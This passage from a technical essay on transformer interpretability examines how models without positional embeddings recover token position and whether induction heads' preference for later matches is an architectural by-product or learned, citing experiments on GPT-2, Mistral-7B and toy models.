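*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the order of scores in one layer and influence across layers. Wu and colleagues prove that influence collapses onto the first token in a model where each layer replaces the vectors completely. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that if each layer instead keeps part of the old vector, the collapse happens only if the total amount of mixing grows without limit.

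Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much each layer mixes in trained models, and compared the predicted influence of each position with measurements in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the method without a residual stream. The measured influence was often highest at the beginning and end of the text. Based on the table, influence may be high at the end because a token keeps much of its own vector. This is quite different from a head giving more attention to later matches than to earlier ones.

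One experiment by Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Farrell's result, because it uses two-layer attention-only networks and measures what they retrieve. Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and the network had to give the label for a final item. In training, the correct label was always at the first or last of the eight places, with equal probability. Wu and colleagues then put the same item in two places, with the correct label at only one, and compared accuracy before and after swapping the two.

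Networks with sinusoidal or rotary position encodings learned to favour both the first and last positions. The network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last, even though training rewarded both. If the mask alone can make a second-layer head favour later tokens, one would expect this network to have learned to favour the last position too.

A lack of layer normalisation may explain why the causal network did not learn to favour the last place. The update rule that Wu and colleagues analyse has no layer normalisation, and without it the second layer's scores in Kim and colleagues' model are flat. If the trained networks follow the same rule, they lacked the step that would have turned shorter vectors into higher scores. Repeating the experiment with layer normalisation before each attention layer would show whether the causal network can learn to favour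 the last place too.

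## Can a transformer without positional embeddings count positions or find the previous token?

The tilt in L1H6 requires only a rough cue to position, such as the smaller norms of first-layer head outputs at later tokens. Finding a match requires more precise information, because the induction circuit relies on a previous-token head, which has to pick out one token and ignore its neighbours. In the studied model, that head is L0H3, and it depends on the positional embeddings. Without them, a transformer could build the textbook circuit only if the causal mask were enough to identify the token just before the current one.

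*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) credits a 2019 paper by Irie and colleagues with discovering that causal language models can work without explicit positional encodings. The result holds for models with several layers, a condition that matters a great deal for a previous-token head.

### One layer cannot tell earlier tokens apart by position

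In the first layer of a NoPE model, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there. As Zuo and colleagues point out, reordering the earlier tokens therefore doesn't change the output at the current token. For example, a first-layer head computes the same output at [D] in [A][B][C][D] as in [C][A][B][D]. The causal mask doesn't change this, because it hides only later tokens.

In *Sparse attention 2* (2026), Liu trained a toy model to output the second-to-last token, so [A][B][C][D] should give [C]. The model has a single attention layer, no feed-forward layer and no positional embeddings. Liu expected it to do no better than guessing from the whole vocabulary.

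With only two tokens in the context, however, the model solved the task. Its token embeddings settled on a circle, and its query and key matrices combined into a score of

$$s = -c\,(E_{\text{current}} \cdot E_{\text{other}})$$

where $c$ is a large positive number. A vector on a circle has its highest dot product with itself, so the minus sign gives the current token the lowest score. The head finds the previous token by avoiding the current one.

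In longer contexts, this trick leaves several candidates for the previous token. Liu gives the best achievable perplexity as $\frac{C-2}{C-1}V$ for a context of $C$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, or 20 for four tokens and a vocabulary of 30. That is too pessimistic as a general limit, because a model wide enough to represent all three earlier tokens could give each a probability of one third, for a perplexity of 3, though it still could not tell which came last. Liu reports that the formula matches the toy models, probably because their embeddings are very small.

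*Sparse attention 4* (Liu, 2026) added positional embeddings to the same model as a control. With four tokens and a vocabulary of 30, the model learned to attend to the third token, but only approximately, and it did worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context. This task is still easier than L0H3's, because the toy model always attends from the fourth position to the third, while L0H3 has to attend one position back from anywhere in the sequence.

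### Counting by the attention on BOS

A second layer can use what the first layer wrote, and there the mask does help. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a NoPE model can recover exact positions. Their construction needs one head and a BOS token. If we count tokens from 1, so that BOS is token 1, it works as follows:

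1. All tokens have the same key. The head at token $t$ therefore gives each of the $t$ available tokens a weight of $1/t$.
2. The value is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. The head's output is then the share of attention on BOS, $1/t$, which it writes to an unused coordinate of the residual stream.
3. A feed-forward layer converts $1/t$ into $t$.
4. In a later layer, the query at token $t$ contains the pair $(1, -t)$ and the key at token $i$ contains the pair $(i, 1)$.

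The score between the two tokens is

$$s_{ti} = \text{content} + (1,-t)\cdot(i,1) = \text{content} - (t-i)$$

so it falls by 1 with every step back. The term $-t$ is the same for every key in the row and drops out in the softmax. What actually changes the attention is the $i$ in the key, which raises the score of later tokens.

An attention-only transformer has no feed-forward layer for step 3. Its weight matrices can scale $1/t$ or add to it, but they can't turn it into $t$. The softmax and layer normalisation are nonlinear, but neither can easily invert $1/t$. The model can still use the BOS share without inverting it, because multiplying the share by a negative number in each key makes later tokens score higher.

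However, the steps between neighbouring tokens soon become tiny. The table shows the multiplier needed for a token's successor to score 5 higher than the token itself. The last column repeats the calculation for a head that scores BOS 3.9 higher than ordinary tokens, rather than the same.

| Token | BOS share here | BOS share at the next token | Difference | Multiplier needed | Multiplier if BOS scores 3.9 higher |
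|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 = 0.2000 | 1/6 = 0.1667 | 0.033 | 150 | 297 |
| 50 | 1/50 = 0.0200 | 1/51 = 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 12,750 | 990 |
| 500 | 1/500 = 0.002000 | 1/501 = 0.001996 | 0.000004 | 1.25 million | 30,000 |

A multiplier of 12,750 would work for every token up to the 50th, but it would also magnify any error in the shares. The shares at tokens 50 and 51 differ by only 2%, so small differences between the scores of ordinary tokens could easily obscure that difference. Giving BOS a higher score makes later positions easier to distinguish and the earliest ones slightly harder. An attention-only model could combine several heads that score BOS differently, so that each distinguishes positions best in a different part of the text.

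Favoring the later of two distant matches takes a much smaller multiplier. The BOS share is 0.10 at token 10 and 0.02 at token 50, so a multiplier of about 2.3 is enough to give the later token 20% more attention. The same signal can therefore produce a clear preference for later matches even though it is almost useless for finding the previous token.

Rounding also limits the count. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses NoPE transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits. When a head adds up its attention from left to right, the running total can become so large that one more token no longer changes it. With eight significant binary digits, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Nowak and colleagues prove that no such model, however deep, can tell for every input length whether a symbol has occurred an odd or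 an even number of times. Rounding is no obstacle with 48 tokens, but it prevents the construction from counting exactly on arbitrarily long inputs.

It is less clear whether training finds anything like this construction. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 12-layer models from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, reversing and addition. On most tasks, the models were almost perfect at the lengths used in training, with or without positional encodings. So deep NoPE models can learn to handle order, as Haviv and colleagues also found.

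To see how the NoPE models did it, Kazemnejad and colleagues fed the same inputs to models with different encodings and compared their attention patterns. The NoPE patterns were closest to those of a model with T5's encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens. They were least like those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This suggests that NoPE models learn relative distance more than absolute position. But the comparison uses only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, and it doesn't show how those heads compute distance. These models also had feed-forward layers, so they could have used step 3.

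### From a tilt to a previous-token head

Even with an exact count, the score $-(t-i)$ peaks at the current token, not the previous one. In a long row with equal content scores, the current token gets 63% of the attention, the previous token 23% and the one before that 9%. A previous-token head must also avoid the current token, and Liu's toy model shows that a head can learn to do this from token identity alone. With the current token excluded, the previous token gets 63%. If the score falls by 5 per step instead of 1, the previous token gets 99.3%, as in Wang and colleagues' construction.

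A head can therefore find the previous token if its attention scores rise steeply toward recent tokens but are low for the current token. The rise could come from the BOS share, or from the similarity between neighbouring averages that Zuo and colleagues describe. Similarity separates adjacent positions more clearly. For a query at token 50 and evenly weighted averages, it is 0.990 at token 49 and 0.980 at token 48, a gap about 24 times as large as the one between the BOS shares, 1/48 and 1/49.

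Two layers seem to be enough in practice. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda trained a toy transformer without positional embeddings to predict the previous token and found that a two-layer model could learn to do it. A commenter on the forum copy of the post guessed that this would fail without the causal mask, and Nanda agreed, because the problem would then be "purely symmetric". The evidence is slight, since Nanda calls it a small toy question and the post gives neither an accuracy nor a mechanism. The result is consistent with the argument so far, in which the first layer marks position and the second uses the marks.

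A NoPE model therefore needs at least three layers to form the textbook induction circuit, because the induction head can only read the previous-token information after the second layer has written it. The studied model has two layers, so it could not form the same circuit if it were retrained without positional embeddings.

A transformer without positional embeddings might manage a rough substitute for finding the previous token. Suppose a first-layer head averages all tokens so far evenly and copies their identities. Before the first [A], the average contains no [A]. At the first [A], in position $t$, [A] makes up $1/t$ of the average, and its share then shrinks with each new token. A second-layer head at the final [A] could attend to keys with a large share of [A] but give low scores to tokens that are [A] themselves. Its highest score would then fall on [B], the first token after [A].

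This works without a previous-token head, but it has the same poor resolution as the BOS share. If [B] is token 5, it scores 1/5 and the next token scores 1/6, but if [B] is token 50, the scores are 1/50 and 1/51. It would also handle two matches quite differently from how L1H6 does. In the last of the seven arrangements, where [B] is the fourth token and [C] the twelfth, [A] makes up 1/4 of the average at [B] and 2/12 at [C], so the head would favour the earlier match. None of these experiments tested for such a circuit.

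### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 small has learned positional embeddings, but its sharpest previous-token head, L4H11 in the fifth of 12 layers, hardly depends on their fine detail. On average, the head gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens together. Its attention pattern stays nearly the same when every ten neighbouring positions share the average of their embeddings. The order of tokens within each group must then come from the causal mask.

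Earlier heads such as L2H2 find the previous token by combining three effects. Around the current position, L2H2's scores rise towards later tokens, and the mask removes every token after the current one. L2H2 also gives low scores to tokens that match the current token, including the current token itself, so the previous token gets the highest score. L4H11 mostly combines the signals of six such heads from lower layers, and its scores peak cleanly at the previous token.

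This method works poorly when the same token occurs twice in a row, because a head that avoids everything matching the current token also avoids the previous one. L4H11 does have difficulty with such repeats. L0H3 in the two-layer model should do better, because on random text it attends to the previous token based on position, not by avoiding a match.

GPT-2's copying also depends partly on L4H11. On one prompt, the model repeats a string and gives the next word, "turtle", a probability of 99%. Altering L4H11's attention pattern can make "pirate" look as if it followed the right token. When L4H11's output is also doubled, the model gives "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. Without the doubling, altering the pattern has little effect, presumably because other heads also record the previous token.

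None of this proves that the mask alone is enough. The averaged embeddings still give every token's position to within ten places. L2H2 also needs positional information that the first layers have written into the residual stream, because averaging that information in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly disrupts the head. In another test, blocking attention to the previous token at every fifth position in the first four layers disrupted L4H11 at those positions. But the block also disables the early previous-token heads, so L4H11 would fail whether those heads got their positions from the mask or from the embeddings.

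### Absolute position in models with rotary embeddings

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, find that absolute position affects attention even with rotary embeddings, which should make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. For each head, they fit the best value for every distance, then measure how much more of the variance the two absolute positions explain, which they call leakage. The main texts were 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, but in one model random tokens gave about the same average leakage as natural text.

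Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources. The first is the softmax denominator, which has more terms in later rows. The second is the residual stream, particularly the activity at position 0. The token there can attend only to itself, so if it is always BOS, its vector at each layer is the same for every text. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, that vector is also about 14 times as long as a typical vector in the middle of a sequence. Heads that attend to it pass the same signal on to later positions.

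Ruscio and colleagues separated the two sources of leakage by removing the causal mask from the trained models, so that every row sums the same number of terms. They attribute the leakage that disappears to the mask and the rest to the residual stream.

| Model | Leakage at positions 0–4 | Same, without the mask | Share attributed to the mask | Leakage at positions 25–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.050 | 80% | 0.016 |
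| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.114 | 62% | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.161 | 49% | 0.017 |

The positions in the table are those of the attending token. Most of the leakage occurs in the first 25 tokens. Leakage over the second group of seven positions is about a quarter of that over the first five, and it falls by roughly half again over the next thirteen. A denominator behaves this way, because adding a sixth term to a row changes it much more than adding a fifty-first.

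These shares are rough, because the share attributed to the mask includes more than the denominator's effect. Removing the mask lets every token average over the whole text, which also removes norm shrinkage and anything else the mask contributes to the residual stream. It is also unclear what the leakage measures. Ruscio and colleagues define it on the scores before the softmax, which the denominator of the same layer cannot affect. But removing the mask halves the leakage even in Mistral's lowest layer, where those scores come straight from the token embeddings and should not change. The measurements therefore apparently include the softmax.

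Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding at position 0 in Llama-3.2-3B with a random token's embedding. Leakage at the first five positions fell from 0.115 to 0.068, a 40% drop. This test also ran without the causal mask, so the 40% applies only to the leakage from the residual stream. The reduction is about 16% of the leakage in the intact model. Without the mask, position 0 also attends to other tokens, so its activity is no longer fixed in the way the explanation assumes. They do not identify the source of the other 60%.

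### Why the denominator alone cannot favour later tokens

The softmax denominator does leak positional information, but it doesn't create a recency bias, because all the keys in a row share it. A longer row lowers every weight by the same factor. If [B] and [C] have equal scores, they get equal attention whether the row has 12 tokens or 1,000.

The denominator can cause a preference between [B] and [C] only through another layer. In the first layer, the two tokens are in different rows of the attention matrix, so a head that attends evenly writes a different BOS share into the residual stream at each of them. In the second layer, both tokens are keys in the same row, and the difference in BOS share can give them different scores.

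### A first-layer head that supplies position

A four-layer attention-only transformer from the same family as the studied model contains a head of this kind. The evidence comes from how the model completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to Python functions. For example, if a function has the arguments "load", "size" and "files", its docstring describes each one on a line that starts with "param" and the argument's name. After the third "param", the model should therefore predict "files".

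Head 1.4, which is in the second layer like L1H6, acts as an induction head at the third "param". The first "param" came before "load" and the second before "size", so the head has two possible matches, as in [A][B] … [A][C] … [A]. It attends much more to the later match, "size", and heads in the fourth layer use that information to find "files" in the function's definition.

This model has positional embeddings, but swapping those of the two matches before they reach head 1.4 barely changes the head's attention. Swapping the attention patterns of a first-layer head, 0.4, at the two matches reverses head 1.4's preference between them. Head 0.4 gives nearly constant scores, so its attention weights fall as the number of available tokens grows. By far its largest weight is on BOS.

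So a trained attention-only model uses the first two steps of Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, or something very close to them, and its second layer reads the result without an intervening feed-forward layer. BOS probably carries the signal, but the swap doesn't prove this because it exchanged head 0.4's whole attention pattern, not just the weight on BOS. Exchanging the BOS weights alone would settle the question.

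This is better evidence on the question of two matches than the ablations of L1H6, because both matches remain in place and it measures the preference between them. It also makes overlapping context an unlikely explanation for head 1.4's behavior, since the swap leaves the surrounding words unchanged. However, the result comes from batches of 50 prompts in one format, and head 1.4 does other things elsewhere. For instance, at a comma it usually attends to the last few tokens.

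L1H6 may get its position information differently. Head 1.4 depends on one first-layer head for a strong preference, while *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports a slight preference that doesn't depend on any particular first-layer head. Several heads in the two-layer model might each carry a weak position signal. Farrell could test this by swapping the attention patterns of L0H1 or another broadly attending head at [B] and [C], leaving L0H3 unchanged so that L1H6 can still find both matches.

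## Is the preference for later tokens a by-product of the architecture or something training selects?

Training would have favored a strong preference for later tokens in head 1.4 of the docstring model, because later heads need information about which argument came last. Nobody has found a task that depends on the much weaker preference in L1H6. It may help a little on ordinary text, or it may be a side effect with no use.

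### The case for a by-product

Farrell leans towards the view that the preference for later tokens is a by-product. Because the preference remained after the ablations, Farrell argues in *'Recency bias' in an induction head* that it appears to be "intrinsic to the architecture". If L1H6 needed position to predict well, it could also have used the positional information that L0H4 writes.

Whether L1H6 favors later or earlier tokens depends on learned weights, so calling the preference "intrinsic to the architecture" is a little too strong. A more careful claim is that training set the head's weights for other purposes, such as finding matches, and the preference for later tokens was a side effect.

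The point about L0H4 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if L1H6 can read position from L0H4, training could have used the same signal to cancel the tilt. Since the tilt is still there, either it helps the model's predictions or it hurts them too little for training to remove it.

The cost would indeed be tiny. In Farrell's six-token patterns, the later continuation was about 15% more likely than the earlier one. Suppose the two were really equally likely and nothing else could follow. The model would then give them 53.5% and 46.5% instead of 50% each, and its average loss would rise by

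$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\times 0.535)-\tfrac12\ln(2\times 0.465)\approx 0.0025$$

nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. The model pays this only at tokens where two equally good matches compete. Over 22 billion training tokens, even a small, consistent pressure could change a head, but training could also easily leave an error of this size alone.

### When a recent match is the better guide

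Whether recency helps depends on how the token after [A] is generated. If each successor of [A] within a text is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, the order of the earlier successors carries no information, so a head should give every match equal weight. For example, the best prediction is the same whether the earlier successors were [B], [B] and [C] or [C], [B] and [B].

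Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on this problem. They generated each training sequence from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, and used new random transition probabilities for every sequence. The model therefore had to estimate the probabilities from the context. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that [B] comes next is

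$$P([B]\mid[A]) = \frac{c_{AB}+1}{N_A+k}$$

where $c_{AB}$ is the number of times [B] has followed [A], $N_A$ the number of times anything has followed [A], and $k$ the size of the vocabulary. With three tokens in the vocabulary and the successors [B], [B] and [C], the answer is 1/2 for [B], 1/3 for [C] and 1/6 for the third token.

The models learned to attend to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and their predictions were close to optimal. Edelman and colleagues call such heads statistical induction heads. Their hand-built version of the circuit, like Wang and colleagues', uses position only in the first layer. But the trained models could still have a small preference for later tokens, since a preference like that of L1H6 would add only a few thousandths of a nat to the loss.

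The 1 and the $k$ in the formula keep the model from being too confident after one or two observations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) traces such added counts to the attention on BOS. For example, if each of the $N_A$ matches has weight $w$ before the softmax normalizes, and BOS has weight $b$, BOS receives $b/(N_A w+b)$ of the attention. The head can use that share for a default prediction, which fades as matches accumulate. This mechanism doesn't require the head to favour recent matches either. In the paper's account, a match's weight depends on how much of its context agrees with the current one.

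Recency matters when the source changes. Let $h$ be the probability that a new source replaces the old one between two occurrences of [A], and suppose first that each source always follows [A] with the same token. If [A] was followed by [B] and later by [C], the source must have changed, so [B] is out of date. With $h = 0.2$, the next token is [C] with a probability of at least 0.8, and [B] is very unlikely if the vocabulary is large, so a head that divided its attention equally between the two would predict badly.

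Most sources are less predictable than that. Let $r$ be the probability that two draws from the same source agree, and suppose that the sources themselves come at random from a Dirichlet distribution, the family that Edelman and colleagues also use, over a large vocabulary. The calculation has three steps:

1. An unchanged source produces a different token the second time with probability $1-r$. After [B] and then [C], the odds that the source changed in between are therefore $\frac{h}{(1-h)(1-r)}$.
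2. If the source changed, only [C] is informative, and [C] comes next with probability $r$.
3. If it did not change, [B] and [C] are equally likely, each with probability $\frac{r}{1+r}$.

Combining these gives

$$\frac{P([C])}{P([B])} = 1+\frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The source may also change after the second match. This makes both matches equally useless, so it cancels out of the ratio.

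| Chance that two draws from one source agree | [C] compared with [B] if the source never changes | 5% chance of a change | 20% chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.06 times as likely | 1.31 times |
| 50% | 1 | 1.16 times | 1.75 times |
| 90% | 1 | 2.00 times | 5.75 times |

When sources have a 20% chance of changing, the latest match dominates only if each source is fairly predictable. The 15% advantage in Farrell's six-token patterns would be about right for sources that repeat themselves half the time and have a 5% chance of changing. So a small preference for later tokens could be what good prediction requires, although nobody has measured how often sources repeat themselves or change in the model's training text.

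In the formula, the ideal preference for the later match depends on the chance of a change between the two matches, not on how far either is from the current token. If changes happen at a steady rate, the preference should grow gradually as the matches move apart. This fits a gentle slope over 48 tokens better than it fits a sudden jump four tokens from the end.

### What recency is worth in real text

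Cache language models offer one measurement. They raise the probability of words that have occurred recently, and *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information* (2008) describes their gains as "slight but constant". Some versions reduce a word's contribution with its age. If the word occurred at position $j$ and the model is predicting position $t$, the contribution is

$$e^{-\alpha(t-j)}$$

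In *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (2018), Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues added such a cache to a recurrent language model trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With a cache of 2,000 words, the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.004 and 0.008, so a word's contribution halves about every 90 to 170 words. At 0.005, the cache lowered the test perplexity from 98.1 to 83.8. They published no results for a 2,000-word cache without decay, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from favouring recent words.

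Weighting earlier words by similarity of context helped more. A neural cache weights each earlier word by how closely the model's internal state at that point resembles its current state, with no penalty for age. With the same 2,000 words, it reached a perplexity of 69.6. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) had reported nearly the same perplexity, 68.9, for 2,000 words, and 81.6 for only 100. Words from far back are therefore still useful when their context resembles the current one.

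These caches count single words, whereas an induction head predicts what follows a particular token, so the two could easily behave differently. In a story about Marta Kowalska, the token after "Marta" may stay the same throughout, while the nouns that follow "the" change whenever the subject does.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) studied successors directly in four novels. Oskin added a rule to a simple word-based predictor that copies whatever followed one earlier occurrence of the current token. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the predictor's agreement with the top guess of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Each rule has two results because Oskin chose the settings on one half of the novels, tested them on the other, and then swapped the halves.

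| Which earlier occurrence the rule copies from | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| The one with the most frequent successor | +0.16 | +0.62 |
| The latest one | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| The one that best matches the context, by simple text rules | up to +0.96 | up to +0.96 |
| The one that 16 selected attention heads attend to | +1.56 | +1.60 |

Choosing the latest occurrence works better than choosing one at random, and using the context works better than either. But the rules are scored on how well they predict Mistral-7B's output, not the text of the novels. If Mistral-7B favours recent successors only as a side effect of its architecture, the latest occurrence will do well in this test even if recency doesn't help predict the novels themselves. Measuring the value of recency would require scoring the same rules against the actual text.

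Training data can shape induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained two-layer models with eight heads per layer and varied how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair. In artificial data, both the frequency and the reliability of the repeated pairs mattered. The data could plausibly also determine which match a head favours, but Aoyama and colleagues did not test that.

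### Heads that read the same input can differ

Saanum and Schulz found that induction heads in the same layer can prefer different positions, which suggests that the architecture doesn't fix the direction of the preference. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first, while head 4 divided its attention about equally among all of them. Head 7 resembled head 4 but also attended to the tokens around each match.

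These heads all read the same residual stream, so each has access to any positional information the causal mask leaves there. Their different preferences must therefore come from their own learned weights.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether the preferences are useful. All seven repetitions continue in the same way, so a head copies the right token whichever one it attends to. The repetitions also differ in more than position. The first is at the start of the text, where heads often place spare attention. The text before the latest repetition is most like the text before the current one, because both follow several copies of the phrase.

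When the repetitions were not equally useful, context mattered more than age. Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words in the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times, in mixed order. At first, head 7 spread its attention over all the versions, but after the first few repetitions it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version.

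An experiment with much smaller transformers shows that opposite preferences can develop when the data favour neither. Each training sequence was a random six-letter block repeated four times. One model had two attention layers, and the other had a single layer with smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's and so make induction possible in one layer. Their losses on ordinary test sequences were similar, at 1.40 for the two-layer model and 1.24 for the one-layer model.

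The one-layer and two-layer models behaved very differently on sequences that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and then ABCDEF. The two-layer model predicted a repeat of the first block much better than a repeat of the second, with losses of 0.73 and 6.42 on the next 12 letters. Guessing evenly among 26 letters would give a loss of 3.26. The one-layer model predicted a repeat of the second block slightly better, with a loss of 0.73, compared with 0.99 for the first.

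In training, all the blocks in a sequence were identical, so copying from the first or the latest gave the same answer. Which block each model copied from was therefore a by-product of its design or of chance. But the last letter, F, has no earlier match in this test, so the result shows which block a model resumes, not how it divides attention between two matches. The one-layer model may not prefer recent matches, since two of its heads copy the letter five places back, which is always correct in a six-letter cycle.

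### Does the tilt grow during training?

If training selects the preference for later tokens, that preference should develop as the model learns. Testing this requires measuring how a head's attention varies with distance. Ji-An and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a random sequence followed by an exact copy. They averaged each head's attention scores by lag, the distance from the earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction head's target is at lag +1.

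In L5H1, the strongest induction head, scores were higher close to the earlier occurrence than far from it, and higher after it than before it. This forward asymmetry and a recency bias both favour later tokens, but the asymmetry is a preference among the neighbours of a single match. Each token had only one earlier occurrence, so the experiment does not show which of two matches L5H1 would favour.

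Ji-An and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training and found that attention became more concentrated around the match as the loss fell. Much of this change occurred in the first ten checkpoints they examined. They suggest that some attention to neighbouring tokens could help when a model locates a match imprecisely, as it does in models of human memory. Removing the 10% of heads that most resembled human recall damaged in-context learning in most of the models, but they acknowledge that those heads may matter for reasons other than the shape of their attention.

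Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, separately measured how attention scores tilt across lags far from the match. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and tested them on 500 common tokens in random order, repeated once. Lag is a token's position relative to the match, the earlier copy of the current token, so a token with a large positive lag is much closer to the current token than the match is. They left out lags between −50 and +50, fitted a straight line to the remaining attention scores and averaged the slopes over the induction heads.

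For GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia text, the slope was 0 before training, rose to 0.0015 after 1,000 training steps and levelled off at about 0.003 after 3,000. If the slope is measured on the scores that enter the softmax, a slope of 0.0029 gives a token about a third more attention than a token 100 places earlier.

A by-product of the architecture could also grow during training, so the growth of the preference is not clear evidence of selection. Between steps 300 and 4,000, the scores of one induction head became about ten times as large. Any slope in those scores would have grown by a similar factor even if the head's relative preference for later tokens had stayed the same. The lack of a slope at the start of training is also consistent with a by-product, because random query and key matrices should not favour either direction on average.

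Mistry and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small with its positional embeddings multiplied by different factors:

| Factor | Average recency slope in induction heads | Number of induction heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0034 | 25 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 0.0029 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.0045 | 15 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 13 | 19.8 |

The slopes in the models with positional embeddings are close to the best decay rates for Verwimp and colleagues' cache, 0.004 to 0.008 per word. One would expect this if training adjusted the heads to how quickly Wikipedia articles change subject. But the slope nearly doubled between factors 1 and 2 while the perplexity stayed the same, so training does not seem to settle on one best value.

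The tilt could still be useful despite the equal perplexities, which are too coarse to detect its effect. A perplexity difference of 0.1 at this level corresponds to about 0.005 nats per token. By the earlier calculation, a 15% preference has an effect of 0.0025 nats, and only at tokens with competing matches.

The first row of the table does not fit Farrell's explanation well. Without positional embeddings, the induction heads had no recency slope, though several other heads had a weak one. If the causal mask were enough to make an induction head favor later tokens, we might expect a slope here. But norm shrinkage changes most over the first few dozen tokens, which would barely affect a straight line fitted across hundreds of lags. These heads also belonged to a 12-layer model that never had positional embeddings, whereas L1H6 had them removed only after training.

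### Competing matches in larger models

The GPT-2 experiments used one match per token. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested the case that matters for L1H6, in which one token has had many different successors. The prompts repeated an anchor token at regular intervals, with random tokens in between, and ended with the anchor. The researchers averaged the probability of each successor over about 5,000 prompts, so that the particular tokens made little difference.

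All seven language models raised the probability of the successors, but they favoured different ones. Mistral-7B preferred late successors. Gemma-2-9B preferred middle successors when there were few repetitions and ones near the end when there were more. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, preferred early ones. It processes text through a running internal state and has no attention heads. A preference for certain positions therefore does not require a causal attention mask.

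Falcon-Mamba is also a problem for a simple version of the selection argument. If a preference for recent successors greatly improved prediction on ordinary text, any capable model trained on such text should learn it. Either the improvement is small, or the architecture and the details of training can outweigh it.

Context again mattered more than position. In a second experiment, the anchor occurred five times, about 200 tokens apart, each time with a different token before and after it. The prompt ended with one of the five preceding tokens and the anchor. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma usually gave the highest probability to the token that had followed this same pair earlier, wherever the pair was in the prompt. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, that probability was generally higher when the earlier pair was near the end.

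A model's preference for recent tokens need not come from its induction heads. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 500 random words, then repeated the middle word. Llama, Mistral and Gemma slightly favoured words near the end of the list. Removing 100 heads tended to strengthen this effect, even when they were the 100 strongest induction heads. At least part of the preference must therefore arise elsewhere in the model, and results for whole models are weak evidence about any one head.

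### Separating distance from content

A head may attend to a recent token because it is recent or because its content fits. To separate the two, one can split the key at position $j$ into a part $P_j$ that depends only on the position and a remainder $E_j$ that depends on the text. For a query $q$, the exponential of the attention score then becomes a product:

$$e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}=e^{q\cdot P_j/\sqrt d}\;\cdot\; e^{q\cdot E_j/\sqrt d}$$

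Applying the softmax to the positional scores alone gives the head's positional kernel, which is how the head would distribute its attention if the content were the same at every position. Averaging the head's keys at each position over about 500 texts gives an estimate of $P_j$, because differences in content largely cancel out. In GPT-2 small, some kernels fall off within a few tokens, some decline slowly, and others, including those of three known induction heads (L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5), are nearly flat.

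A nearly flat kernel can still contain a tilt like the one Mistry and colleagues measured. A common summary of a kernel with weights $a_j$ is its effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, which equals $n$ if the head attends equally to $n$ tokens. With a slope of 0.003 over 512 tokens, the last token gets more than four times the attention of the first, yet the effective number is about 430. On a plot of many heads, such a head would look almost uniform.

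Farrell's average attention on random tokens is a rough version of a positional kernel for L1H6. The two would not agree exactly, because averaging the keys over many texts removes the overlap between a key's past and the query's past, and that overlap may cause part of the tilt. Neither method shows whether position changes how a head responds to a match.

Oskin instead held distance constant and compared matches of different lengths. For each head in Mistral-7B, Oskin divided the attention on the token after a match by the head's average attention to tokens at a similar distance. Across all heads, this ratio was 1.71 after a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match, and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to one-token matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones.

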